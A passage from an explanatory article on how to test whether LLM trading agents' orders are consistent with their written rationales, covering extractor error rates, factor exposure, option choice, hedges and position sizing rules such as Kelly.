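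If we know the parser's error rate, we can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a general formula that allows the two kinds of error to differ:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of real mismatches that the parser flags, and specificity is the share of real matches that it passes. Both are 0.75 in our example, so the estimate is (0.255 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.5 = 1%, which matches the true rate.

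The correction works in theory, but small errors in its inputs can change the result a lot. If we wrongly believed that the parser's error rate was 24%, we would estimate a true mismatch rate of 2.9%, and if we believed it was 26%, we would get −1.0%, which is impossible. Even if we knew the error rate exactly, chance variation in 1,000 orders would make the estimate uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For a parser that is wrong 45% of the time, the denominator is 0.1, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten.

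Extraction errors can also distort comparisons between agents. If one agent considers several options before deciding and another just writes "buying, strong momentum", a phrase parser has more chances to pick the wrong option as the first agent's thesis, so the more thoughtful agent could easily get the worse score.

### Validating an extractor

The obvious way to estimate an extractor's error rate is to have people fill in the same form for a random sample of rationales, without seeing the orders, the extractor's answers or the model's name. The sample has to be fairly large if real mismatches are rare. Even if an extractor makes no mistakes on 300 rationales, we can only be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

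A quicker check is to read every rationale that the extractor flags, which in the example above means 255 texts rather than 1,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the real mismatches that the extractor missed, so the measured mismatch rate would be about 0.75% rather than the true 1%.

At least two people should label the same texts, because they may not agree on what the fields mean. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two readers each answer "buy" 90% of the time at random, they will agree on 82% of texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

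kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much automated methods can disagree when applied to the same text. Young collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to a wrong answer after a hint in the question, and tested whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. A set of 38 text patterns detected an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, detected an acknowledgement in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the patterns and panel, but seventh by Sonnet.

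For sycophancy, one type of hint, the panel method and Sonnet agreed 56.5% of the time, when chance would have produced 53.7%, giving a kappa of 0.06. Of the cases where they disagreed, 883 passed under the panel method but failed under Sonnet, and only 2 did the reverse. The panel method's patterns looked for any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. More data would not settle that kind of disagreement, so a trading schema needs a written definition that says, for example, whether a passing mention of strong earnings makes earnings part of the thesis.

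Qu and Chen checked a language-model judge against a person. One of the two researchers rated 50 decisions on how well the portfolio followed from the agent's analysis, without seeing the models' names or the judge's scores. The rank correlation with the judge was 0.60, close to the 0.65 between two different language-model judges. But when Qu and Chen added more raters, the raters' average scores spread over about one point on a five-point scale. Such a judge may be good enough to rank agents by consistency, but not to establish that an agent is consistent 90% of the time. An independent panel would also be a more convincing check than one of the researchers.

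A language model may label text poorly even when human labellers agree with each other. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied how errors in automated labelling lead researchers to wrong statistical conclusions, and found no correlation between this risk and how well human labellers agreed. Researchers using only 100 human labels found effects that did not exist about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and automated labels without correcting for errors. For a small study, it may be better to label the rationales by hand than to use an extractor.

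Testers should publish an error rate for each field, divided into wrong values, omissions and invented values, along with the share of texts the extractor could not read. An extractor might be right about direction 99% of the time but about the horizon only 70% of the time. An average across fields would understate its accuracy on direction and greatly overstate its accuracy on the horizon.

The program that compares the fields with the orders needs testing too, especially if a rule depends on earlier prices. In the *MintEval* experiment, Wang and colleagues also had the models turn the traders' messages into code. Even when the smaller models had read every rule correctly, 79% of their working programs disagreed with the original program on more than a tenth of the periods in which either program held or called for a position. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better, but its code still disagreed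 this much in 27.5% of its tasks. One typical bug recalculated a stop-loss from the latest price instead of the entry price. A checker with that bug would set the stop at the wrong price and record an error when the agent didn't sell there.

Wang and colleagues gave the programs to a language-model judge from *QuantCode-Bench* (2026), which reads code to check whether it matches a written strategy. The judge approved all 175 of the faulty programs it examined. The errors appeared only when the researchers ran each program and the original on the same prices. A tester can run a similar check on a small scale by working out the correct orders by hand for a few short price histories and comparing them with the program's orders.

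## Which direction and which instrument does a thesis imply?

Whether an order is a buy or a sell doesn't determine which price moves would make the agent money, so we can't test direction just by checking that a bullish agent bought and a bearish agent sold. A put option, for example, gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price (the strike) until a set date (the expiry). This right becomes more valuable as the share price falls, so buying a put is a bearish trade. An agent that sells only part of its shares, on the other hand, still has a bullish position.

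A better test checks both the sign of the change in exposure that the order causes and the sign of the agent's exposure afterwards.

| Order | Side | Change in exposure | Exposure afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy one put contract, with no other holdings | Buy | −40 shares | −40 shares |
| Sell one put contract, with no other holdings | Sell | +40 shares | +40 shares |
| Sell 100 of 500 shares | Sell | −100 shares | +400 shares |
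| Buy back 100 of 200 shares sold short | Buy | +100 shares | −100 shares |

The table assumes that a contract covers 100 shares and that the put has a delta of −0.4. Delta is the change in an option's value, per share covered, when the share price rises by $1. For small price moves, this put contract therefore behaves like a short position in 40 shares.

Suppose an agent writes "this share will fall" and sells 100 of its 500 shares. The change in exposure has the right sign, but the remaining position doesn't, because the agent will lose money on the other 400 shares if the price falls. The same order would have been consistent with "I am less confident now, so I am trimming". In an account that does not allow short positions, the most bearish position is to own no shares, so a tester should accept an exposure of zero.

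### Calculating exposure

Many theses are about something broader than one share, such as the oil price, an industry or the whole market. These are called factors, and an agent's exposure to one of them is a sum over everything it holds:

exposure = Σ (value of holding × sensitivity of holding to the factor)

Short positions have negative values. A sensitivity of 1.4 means the holding tends to rise by 1.4% when the factor rises by 1%. A $10,000 holding then has an exposure of $14,000 and tends to gain about $140 when the factor rises by 1%. For an option, we first multiply the value of the shares it covers by its delta. One put contract on 100 shares priced at $50 each, with a delta of −0.4, counts as −$2,000 of the share (100 × $50 × −0.4).

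The tester applies the formula to the holdings before and after the order. Sensitivities are usually estimated by regressing the holding's daily returns on the factor's, and the data should all predate the order. *From Knowing to Doing* uses a version of this sum with portfolio weights instead of dollar values, and finds that language-model agents' portfolios are weighted towards volatile stocks whose prices have recently moved.

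European short-selling rules take a similar approach. *Net Short Positions Pursuant to Article 3(7)(b)* requires traders to count every instrument that would benefit them if the share's price changed, and to adjust for delta. The rules also count shares held through a basket. Under Better Regulation's *Annex II, Part 1*, call options (which give the right to buy) on 100 shares do not fully cancel a short sale of 100 shares, because the delta adjustment makes the options count for less.

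### A stock view without a sector bet

Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of a chipmaker's stock and writes, "This is a view on the company, with no bet on the sector." If the stock's sensitivity to the sector is 1.4, the purchase adds $14,000 of sector exposure. To cancel it, the agent needs to short about $14,000 of a sector fund, which holds many chip companies and has a sensitivity of 1:

$10,000 × 1.4 − $14,000 × 1 = 0

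If the agent shorts only $10,000 of the fund, the two sides look balanced, but $4,000 of sector exposure remains. A 5% fall in the sector would cost it $200, even if the company did as well against its rivals as the agent expected.

Without the short position, the trade's returns could easily depend more on the sector than on the company. If the stock has a beta of 1.4 to the sector, and typically moves 2% a day while the sector moves 1.2%, the sector accounts for (1.4 × 1.2 / 2)² ≈ 71% of the variance in the stock's returns.

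Since the sensitivity is an estimate, the test needs some tolerance. If we allow the remaining exposure to be up to 20% of the original $14,000, any short position between $11,200 and $16,800 passes. We should also check whether the fund owns the chipmaker. If the chipmaker makes up 10% of the fund, a $14,000 short in the fund includes a $1,400 short in the chipmaker, which cuts the agent's position in the company to $8,600.

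Hedge funds appear to make this kind of trade, which a tester would misread by treating every short sale as bearish. Huang, O'Hara and Zhong (2021), in *Innovation and Informed Trading*, found that before companies reported good earnings surprises, hedge funds' holdings of their stock jumped at the same time as short positions in industry funds. The pattern was stronger for stocks with high industry risk. In an earlier version (2018), they reported that more short selling of an industry fund predicted higher returns on that fund.

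Language-model agents' returns also depend heavily on broad exposures. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models through a total of 91 simulations of rising, falling and crashing US markets. Wang compared each run's daily returns with four factors: the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return, and no run had a statistically significant return left over. The agents' decisions did about as well as the same decisions applied to random stocks from the same sector.

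These results concern profit, so they do not show that the agents contradicted themselves. The accounts also could not hold short positions, so an agent could add a stock without making a new sector bet only by selling other stocks from the same sector to pay for it. But most agents don't promise to avoid sector bets. If the rationale is only "this company will beat its earnings forecast", an ordinary purchase is consistent with it.

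### From a thesis to candidate instruments

If the thesis is about a named company, the tester has to link the name to a ticker. *CCFinance* (Gawronsky, 2026) did this for millions of news articles, using a table of company names and listings with dates. The dates are necessary because exchanges reuse tickers. Sprint's, for example, later passed to a different company. Language-model judges estimated that 96.8% of the accepted links were right, but the system found only 70.8% of the links it should have. In a trading test, a missed link makes a rationale untestable, and a wrong link can create a false mismatch between the rationale and the order.

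A thesis can mention companies that are not its subject. Only 31.9% of the companies that Gawronsky's system linked to an article were the article's subject. Counting only companies named at least three times raised this to 66.1% but missed many subjects. A two-sentence justification will rarely name anything three times, so a tester would do better to extract the instrument along with the words that support it.

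Some theses have implications for companies they do not name. *LLM-Enhanced Dynamic Financial Knowledge Graphs for Cross-Entity Signal Propagation and alpha discovery* (2026) points out that a company's announcement that it will spend more on equipment is also news about demand for its suppliers. To follow such links, the tester needs a map of which companies depend on which.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Latent Edge Measurement*, built such a map by having a language model read the annual reports of 42 large companies and combining the results with the model's background knowledge. The map has 149 links. An AI auditor with web access tried to refute a sample of 30 links and confirmed 88% of those above a minimum strength.

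When two companies do business, one often depends on the other much more than the reverse. If a supplier earns 40% of its revenue from Apple, "Apple will cut its orders" is a reason to sell the supplier's stock. "The supplier will have a bad quarter" is a poor reason to sell Apple stock, because Apple may barely depend on that supplier.

Links can also cross sectors, as 44 of the 149 did. Constellation Energy, a utility, has agreements to sell power to Microsoft and Meta, so an agent might reasonably buy it because it expects a boom in data centres. A tester who relied on sector labels would record a mismatch between that thesis and the order. About 28% of the records from the filings described only a category, such as "uranium suppliers", and could not go on the map. If an agent relies on a link that isn't on the map, it needs to state that link, as in "Microsoft will build more data centres,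 so Constellation will sell more power."

Claims about the whole economy are harder to match to a trade, because an economy-wide change can affect a company in several ways. In early 2025 the US announced tariffs of 25% on imports from Canada but only 10% on Canadian energy. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) still found a negative effect on energy stocks, and suggests that investors were also worried about demand and policy uncertainty. The thesis "tariffs will raise import costs for carmakers" therefore narrows the possible trades far more than "tariffs will hurt", which could justify selling almost anything.

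*THEME* (2025) matches investment themes to stocks by comparing texts. Given a description such as "AI software and chipmakers", it retrieves stocks that fit. It also uses the stocks' past performance to assess how suitable they are as investments. A consistency test should leave out past performance unless the agent mentions it, since otherwise the test would add a claim to the thesis that the agent never made.

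Once we have a list of candidates, we can rank them by exposure to the claim, liquidity and cost. Suppose an agent with $10,000 writes, "Copper will rise 10% in the next month." With some invented figures, the candidates might look like this:

| Instrument | Sensitivity to copper | Variance due to copper | Cost to buy and sell | Traded per day | Predicted gain after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
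| Copper fund | 1.0 | 95% | 0.1% | $50 million | 9.9% |
| Specialist copper miner | 1.3 | 50% | 0.4% | $20 million | 12.6% |
| Diversified miner | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1% | $900 million | 4.9% |
| Small exploration company | 1.8 | 15% | 5.0% | $100,000 | 13.0% |

The predicted gain is 10% times the sensitivity, minus the cost. The exploration company has the highest predicted gain, but a $10,000 order would be a tenth of its daily trading. Wang's stock benchmark caps orders at 1% of average daily volume, or $1,000 here. If we also require copper to explain at least 40% of an instrument's variance, only the fund and the specialist miner remain. An order for either should count as a match, because the agent's sentence contains no reason to prefer one over the other.

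In Wang's benchmark, all five models that traded more than a few times favoured the stocks with the most positive news scores. If one of them cites good news and buys the stock with the best score, the match is weak evidence that it followed its rationale, because it might have bought that stock anyway.

### When an option fits better than shares

Options suit a thesis about how far a price will move, a thesis tied to a date, or an agent that wants a firm limit on its losses. To see why, it helps to split up the change in an option's value, as Xie and Liu (2026), in *SOTA*, do:

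change in value ≈ delta × *dS* + ½ × gamma × *dS*² + vega × *dσ* + theta × *dt*

Here *dS* is the change in the share price, *dσ* is the change in implied volatility (roughly, how much the market expects the share price to move, inferred from option prices), and *dt* is the time that passes. Gamma measures how quickly delta changes as the share price moves. Theta is usually negative for the buyer, since an option loses value as its expiry approaches.

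An agent that expects a big move but doesn't know which way can buy a straddle, which is a call and a put with the same strike and expiry. For a $100 share and a month to expiry, the pair might have a delta near 0, a gamma of 0.07, a vega of 0.23 per percentage point and a theta of −$0.15 a day. If the share moves $5 in either direction in a day, the straddle gains about ½ × 0.07 × 25 − 0.15 = $0.72 per share covered. If implied volatility also falls by 5 points, as it often does after an earnings report, the agent loses $1.15 from that fall and ends up about $0.43 down, even though its order was consistent with its thesis.

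The agent's orders therefore pass the direction test for this thesis if the resulting position has a delta near zero and a positive gamma. Buying only the call would fail, because that is a bet on a rise. If the agent also writes that the market expects too little volatility, vega should be positive too.

A straddle that starts out neutral picks up directional exposure as the share price moves. With a gamma of 0.07, a $5 rise brings its delta to about 0.07 × 5 = 0.35, so a straddle on 100 shares then behaves like 35 shares. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models trade options around earnings announcements. For seven of them, positions that were nominally about volatility picked up directional exposure while the agents held them, and gained between $239 and $1,166 per case from it. These amounts are uncertain, because the approximation used to estimate them often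 left a much larger sum unexplained. A tester should measure delta when the agent places the order, and count later drift against the agent only if it said it would stay neutral.

A firm limit on losses also points to buying options, because the buyer can't lose more than the purchase price. A stop-loss on shares is a weaker limit, because bad news overnight can make the price jump past it. "I must not lose more than $500" is therefore consistent with buying $500 of options, but not $10,000 of shares with a stop-loss 5% below the current price.

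A thesis about a dated event also limits the expiry and the strike. Suppose a share costs $50 and the agent writes, "It will reach $60 after the results on 12 November." An option that expires on 7 November contradicts this thesis. If the share is at $60 on expiry, a call with a strike of $55 and a price of $1 would make $4 a share, but a call with a strike of $62 would expire worthless even though the agent was right. The strike plus the price of the call should therefore be below $60, unless the agent states that it plans to sell the option before it expires.

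Augustin, Brenner and colleagues, in *How do Insiders Trade?*, calculated which options would be most profitable for someone with private but imperfect information about an announcement. If the date is uncertain, the trader should choose a later expiry. If the trader expects a bigger move, the strike should usually be further from the current price, although trading costs limit how far.

Two illegal trades illustrate the difference. The day before a surprise takeover offer for Heinz in February 2013, two traders bought 2,533 June calls with a $65 strike, when the share cost $60.48. The offer was $72.50 a share, and they made about $1.8 million. Before an earnings report from Polycom in April 2006, another trader bought calls that expired the same month. Prosecutors may have been more likely to catch trades that fit this pattern, so Augustin and colleagues also tested their framework on 30,975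 pieces of corporate news. They found that unusual option trading broadly followed the framework.

The type of option also depends on the thesis. Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2015), in *Informed Options Trading prior to M&A Announcements*, found signs of directional trades in options on companies about to be bought and volatility trades in options on the companies buying them. This makes sense because a takeover offer usually raises the target's share price, while the buyer's could rise or fall.

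Language models can translate written intentions into option strategies, but they make mistakes. *From Natural Language to Executable Option Strategies via Large Language Models* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 trading instructions. The larger models chose the right family of strategies, such as a straddle or a covered call, in 72–82% of cases, and captured the stated conditions in about 61–70%. The models were already old by 2026, and newer ones probably do better. A tester who uses a model for this step should still measure its errors, as with any other extractor.

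Sometimes the agent does not choose the exact contract. In Xie and Liu's system, the language model picks a strategy family, whether to buy or sell it, a range of expiries and a target delta. Fixed rules then choose the contracts. The test should cover the model's choices, because a strange strike could come from the rules.

The type of option and its expiry need separate checks, because an agent can choose the right type with the wrong expiry. In another LiveOption task, the agents had standing instructions either to protect a portfolio or to earn income from it. Every option they traded for protection was a put, and every option they traded for income was a call. But Llama 3.3 70B's protective puts averaged 6.4 days to expiry, when the instructed range was 7 to 60, and its income calls averaged 3.3 days, when the range was 7 to 45.

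### Hedges, pairs and netted orders

Some sensible orders seem to contradict the agent's thesis. An agent that owns 500 shares and expects them to rise may buy puts in case the next earnings report is bad. Five put contracts with a delta of −0.4 remove 200 shares' worth of exposure and leave 300, so the agent is still bullish. Fifteen contracts would remove 600 and leave the agent betting on a fall. To make a hedge testable, the agent should state which position it is protecting, how much exposure it wants to remove, and until when: "These puts should offset about 40% of my 500 shares until the results on 12 November."

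The tester also has to check that the agent holds the position it is meant to protect. Luo and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, when instructed to protect a portfolio, held fewer shares than its target on 58 to 246 of 250 trading days in four of the stocks. At the worst point in each, it held no shares at all. Any puts it held then would have been a bet on a fall in the price rather than a hedge.

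A pair trade combines a purchase of one stock with a short sale of another, on the thesis that the first will do better. If the tester scores the short sale alone, it looks like a prediction that the second stock will fall, which the agent may not believe. The rationale needs to name both stocks and the ratio of their position sizes, so that the tester can score the two orders together. Positions of equal dollar value can still leave market exposure. If an agent buys $10,000 of a stock with a market sensitivity of 1.2 and shorts $10,000 of one with a sensitivity of 0.8, it has $4,000 of market exposure left. The agent would have to short $15,000 of the second stock to remove that exposure.

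Rebalancing can make an agent sell a stock it still likes. Suppose it keeps 30% of a $10,000 portfolio in one stock, and the stock rises by 40% while everything else stays flat. The holding is now worth $4,200 in a portfolio of $11,200, or 37.5%, so the agent must sell $840 of the stock to get back to 30%. A tester can't infer the agent's opinion of the stock from this sale, but can score the sale against the rebalancing rule if the agent has stated its target weight and what triggers a trade, for example "30%, and I will rebalance whenever the weight is more than 5 points away."

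The hardest case is an order that combines several theses. Suppose an agent with 1,000 shares expects the company to beat its earnings forecast but also expects the sector to weaken, and it buys 100 shares. Without more detail, almost any order would fit, because either thesis could outweigh the other. The agent should declare how much each thesis contributes, such as "+300 shares for earnings, −200 for the sector." The tester can check that these numbers add up to the order, but the agent could have invented them to fit. Later orders are a better test. If the company misses its forecast and nothing else changes, the agent should sell 300 shares, which is more than the 100 it bought.

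## What size of order does a thesis imply?

We can usually predict the direction of an order from a thesis much better than its size. The direction depends mainly on which price movements the agent expects, but to predict the size we also need to know how sure the agent is, how much it could gain or lose, how volatile the price is, what it already owns, and how much risk it is willing to take, which agents rarely state.

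In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, but their total stakes ranged from $1,471 to $8,660.

A thesis usually implies a position, and the order only has to make up the difference between that position and what the agent already holds. A series of modest orders can add up to a large bet, so the position needs checking as well as the order. Luo and colleagues track both in LiveOption, where they look for agents whose leverage climbs above its starting level as they add to their trades.

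There are four main ways to work out a size, depending on what the agent has stated.

### From a stated risk

The easiest case is an agent that states how much money it is prepared to lose and where it will put its stop-loss:

quantity = money at risk / distance from entry price to stop price

If an agent is willing to risk $500 on a stock priced at $50, with a stop-loss at $45, it risks $5 per share and should buy 500 / 5 = 100 shares, which cost $5,000. A tester who confused "risk $500" with "invest $500" would expect 10 shares and wrongly record a mismatch.

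A wider stop means a smaller position. In an example from CME Group's *The 2% Rule*, a trader with $50,000 risks 2% of it, or $1,000, on Canadian dollar futures. Each tick (the smallest price step) is worth $10 per contract, so the trader can buy five contracts with a stop 20 ticks away, but only two with a stop 50 ticks away. CME Group calls the 2% threshold "completely arbitrary", so a tester shouldn't assume an agent uses it unless the agent has stated it.

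Some agents state the quantity, the stop-loss and the amount at risk, as the prompt in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* requires. We can then check the three numbers against each other.

### From a stated probability

If the agent states a probability, we can use the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the formula for a bet that either wins or loses:

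*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

Here *f* is the share of the bettor's money to stake, *p* is the probability of winning, and *r* is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. In a prediction market, a contract that costs *q* dollars pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The profit per dollar is therefore (1 − *q*) / *q*, and the formula simplifies to:

*f* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

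Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, a prediction-market system that stakes a quarter of this amount. If it had $1,000 and put a probability of 0.60 on a contract priced at $0.50, its stake would be:

¼ × (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) × $1,000 = $50

The agent should therefore buy 100 contracts. Full Kelly would be $200, but only $100 if the right probability were 0.55 rather than 0.60. Xia and colleagues say that most systems that use Kelly stake only a fraction of it because of this sensitivity to errors.

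The stakes can still be large. In March 2026, a contract on crude oil staying below $100 until the end of the month cost $0.346, and Raven-Agent put the probability at 82%. The full Kelly stake was 72.5% of the account. A quarter of that was 18.1%, or $1,812 for a $10,000 account.

The edge, meaning the agent's probability minus the price, does not determine the stake by itself. With a belief of 0.60 at a price of 0.50, the edge is 10 points and full Kelly is 20% of the account. With a belief of 0.95 at a price of 0.90, the edge is only 5 points, but full Kelly is 50%. A tester who expected the larger edge to get the larger stake would rank these two stakes in the wrong order.

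Ordinary code calculates Raven-Agent's stakes, so agreement between its probabilities and stakes mostly shows that the code works. Models that choose their own stakes are less reliable. Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each through a simulated season of English football betting. Nearly every model discussed Kelly in its reasoning, but nine of the 25 runs used no principled sizing rule when placing bets, and in seven the model wrote Kelly code that it never used for betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function, never called it, and ended one run by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on one match.

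If an agent writes "I will stake a quarter of Kelly", we can test whether its stakes are a quarter of what the Kelly formula gives. We shouldn't apply this test if the agent only mentions Kelly in passing, because that doesn't commit it to using the formula.

### From volatility

Shares have no fixed payoff like a prediction-market contract, so agents that trade them often size positions by volatility, the standard deviation of an instrument's returns:

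weight = target volatility / volatility of the instrument

An agent that wants a holding to contribute 10% annual volatility to its account should put half the account into a share with 20% annual volatility, or a quarter into one with 40%.

If the agent hasn't stated a target, we may be able to work one out. Bell, Haghani and White (2026), in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, use a rule known as the Merton share:

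target volatility = Sharpe ratio / risk aversion

The Sharpe ratio is the expected return above cash divided by volatility, and risk aversion is a number that is higher for more cautious investors. Putting the two formulas together gives:

weight = expected return above cash / (risk aversion × volatility²)

How much an agent should cut its position when volatility rises depends on its sizing rule and on whether its expected return has also changed. If volatility doubles, an agent with a fixed volatility target should halve its position, but an agent that uses the Merton share and still expects the same return should cut it to a quarter. The position should shrink under both rules, but Barton and colleagues found almost no relation between volatility and leverage in their Hyperliquid fleet.

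Bell and colleagues gave four models the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with any mention of market moves removed. The models bet on US shares and Treasury bonds, with instructions to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, whose risk aversion Bell and colleagues put at 2 to 4. At that risk aversion, even a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3, about what the best of the standard models achieved, implies a daily volatility of only 7.5% to 15%. The models' actual volatility was about 20% to 40%, although all four gave excellent explanations of Kelly betting when asked about a biased coin.

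### Working backwards from a holding

We can also start from the position and calculate the return that would justify it. This is called reverse optimisation. Florencio (2026), in *Grounding Investor Views*, gives the general formula:

implied returns = risk aversion × covariance matrix × weights

The covariance matrix describes how much each asset's returns vary and how closely they move together. For one asset considered alone, the formula is the Merton share rearranged. If an agent has 10% of its account in a share with 30% volatility, and its risk aversion is 2.5, the implied return is:

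2.5 × 0.30² × 0.10 = 0.0225

So the holding makes sense if the agent expects the share to beat cash by 2.25% a year. The value of 2.5 is an assumption; *Enhancing Black-Litterman Portfolio via Hybrid Forecasting Model* (2025) uses it as a world average.

Fischer Black and Robert Litterman built a portfolio model on this calculation to combine investors' views with market equilibrium (Goldman Sachs, 1991). The model calculates the returns that would make each asset's weight in the whole market optimal, then adjusts those returns for the investor's own views. An investor with no views holds the market portfolio.

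The agent's other holdings can change the answer a lot. Suppose the other 90% of the account is in a market fund with 16% volatility and a correlation of 0.7 with the share. The covariance between them is 0.30 × 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.0336, so the share's implied return becomes:

2.5 × (0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.0336) ≈ 0.098

The same 10% holding now implies a return of 9.8% a year rather than 2.25%, because the share adds to a risk the agent already has. Before comparing this figure with the return stated in the rationale, we have to convert both to the same period. "Up 2% this month", for example, is a rate of about 24% a year.

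### Why one order rarely refutes a thesis

Suppose the agent considers the share alone and writes that it will beat cash by 20% over the year. With a risk aversion of 2.5, it should put about 89% of its account into the share. If it puts in only 10%, it may not believe its own forecast, or it may believe the forecast and have a risk aversion of about 22, which would make 10% optimal. That would be extremely cautious, but nothing in the rationale rules it out.

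If we don't know an agent's risk aversion, its views don't determine the size of its order. *Bayesian Alternatives to the Black-Litterman Model* (2018) points out that investors with the same views but different risk aversion hold the same portfolio scaled up or down, so doubling risk aversion halves every weight. If we don't know the agent's expected returns either, we can rule out even less from the order. *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (2019) gives a formula for finding expected returns that would make any given portfolio optimal.

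People also choose very different sizes when given the same odds. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each to bet on a coin, and told them it had a 60% chance of landing heads. The bets paid even odds, equivalent to a belief of 0.60 at a price of 0.50, so full Kelly was 20% of the bankroll. The average bet was 15%, but 18 participants bet everything on a single flip.

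Some of these bets were mistakes, since a few people went all in on tails. But Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, shows that going all in can be rational for someone with money outside the game. A player with $10,000 in the bank and $25 in the game has a full Kelly stake of $2,005 on a single flip, so staking all $25 is cautious. Going all in may also be rational for a trading agent if its account is a tiny part of its owner's wealth.

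Bell and colleagues showed that a model's risk appetite can be easy to change. They told a high-reasoning version of Claude to read their book on position sizing and play the *Wall Street Journal* game again. Its average bet on shares fell from 5.2 times its wealth to 1.7 times, while the share of bets it got right barely changed, from 67.9% to 65.3%.

Raven-Agent provides a more direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues replayed its archive under five trading policies, using the same markets, prices and forecast probabilities each time. The archive contains 59 decisions to open a position, of which 44 passed the system's filters and only 18 have a matching record of a fill.

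| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Return on stake | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on every edge above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass the risk filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
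| Same filtered trades, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

Some of the spread comes from trading different markets. But the policies in the first two rows made the same 58 trades, so the gap between −10.7% and −55.5% comes entirely from how they divided the same $580. The policies in the last two rows also made identical trades, and changing only the stake sizes turned a small loss into a gain. All five policies are consistent with the agent's forecasts, because they bet only when its probability was above the price.

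The sample is far too small to show that quarter-Kelly is the best rule. The intervals also treat the trades as independent, although bets on related events, such as different oil-price thresholds, can win or lose together. A larger replay of 132 trades used only fixed stakes, so it provides no further evidence about sizing.

A single order can refute a rationale that states a size, an amount at risk or a sizing rule. If the rationale states none of these, a tester should accept a wide range of sizes. For example, with a belief of 0.60, a price of 0.50 and an account of $1,000, the range could run from $25 (an eighth of Kelly) to $200 (full Kelly).

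### Testing many orders from one agent

If an agent has placed many orders, we can estimate its risk appetite instead of guessing it. For bets with stated probabilities, we divide each stake by the full Kelly stake and take the median. If an agent's past ratios are 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, it seems to stake about a quarter of Kelly, and a new bet at 1.1 times Kelly would look strange. We should estimate the ratio from earlier orders and test it on later ones, because otherwise a strange order would shift the estimate we judge it against.

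Similar methods work for whole portfolios. In *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, Yu, Wang and Dong (2020) estimated risk tolerance from a series of portfolios and market prices. For 20 months of portfolios from an automated trading system, their estimates were consistent with the risk settings they had given the system.

*Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (Cha, Pham and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods can identify risk aversion only if expected returns and risks vary enough between observations. If an agent always expects a 5% gain and always buys the same amount, we can't tell whether its risk appetite is steady or it ignores its forecasts.

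Risk appetite can also change over time. In one of the KellyBench runs, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. A tester should allow for a change like this if the agent announces it before its next bet. But if the tester lets the estimate of risk appetite change freely with every order, it can fit any order size, and the thesis again makes no testable prediction about size.

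Many agents don't state a probability or an expected return, only a confidence score. We can't calculate a stake from this, but we can check whether the agent's orders are larger when it is more confident. A rank test does this without assuming any particular formula. Here are six invented orders:

| Stated confidence | Size, share of account | Confidence rank | Size rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
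| 0.55 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 5% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 4% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 6% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 9% | 5 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an order's two ranks and *n* is the number of orders. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89. If we shuffled the sizes at random, only 12 of the 720 possible arrangements would give a correlation at least this high, so chance would produce one about 1.7% of the time.

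Real correlations will usually be weaker, so a test needs more orders. With 30 orders, chance alone will produce a correlation of 0.36 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in 20. With 100 orders, the figure is about 0.2. The test should include only orders that open or add to positions, because the size of an exit depends mostly on what the agent already holds.

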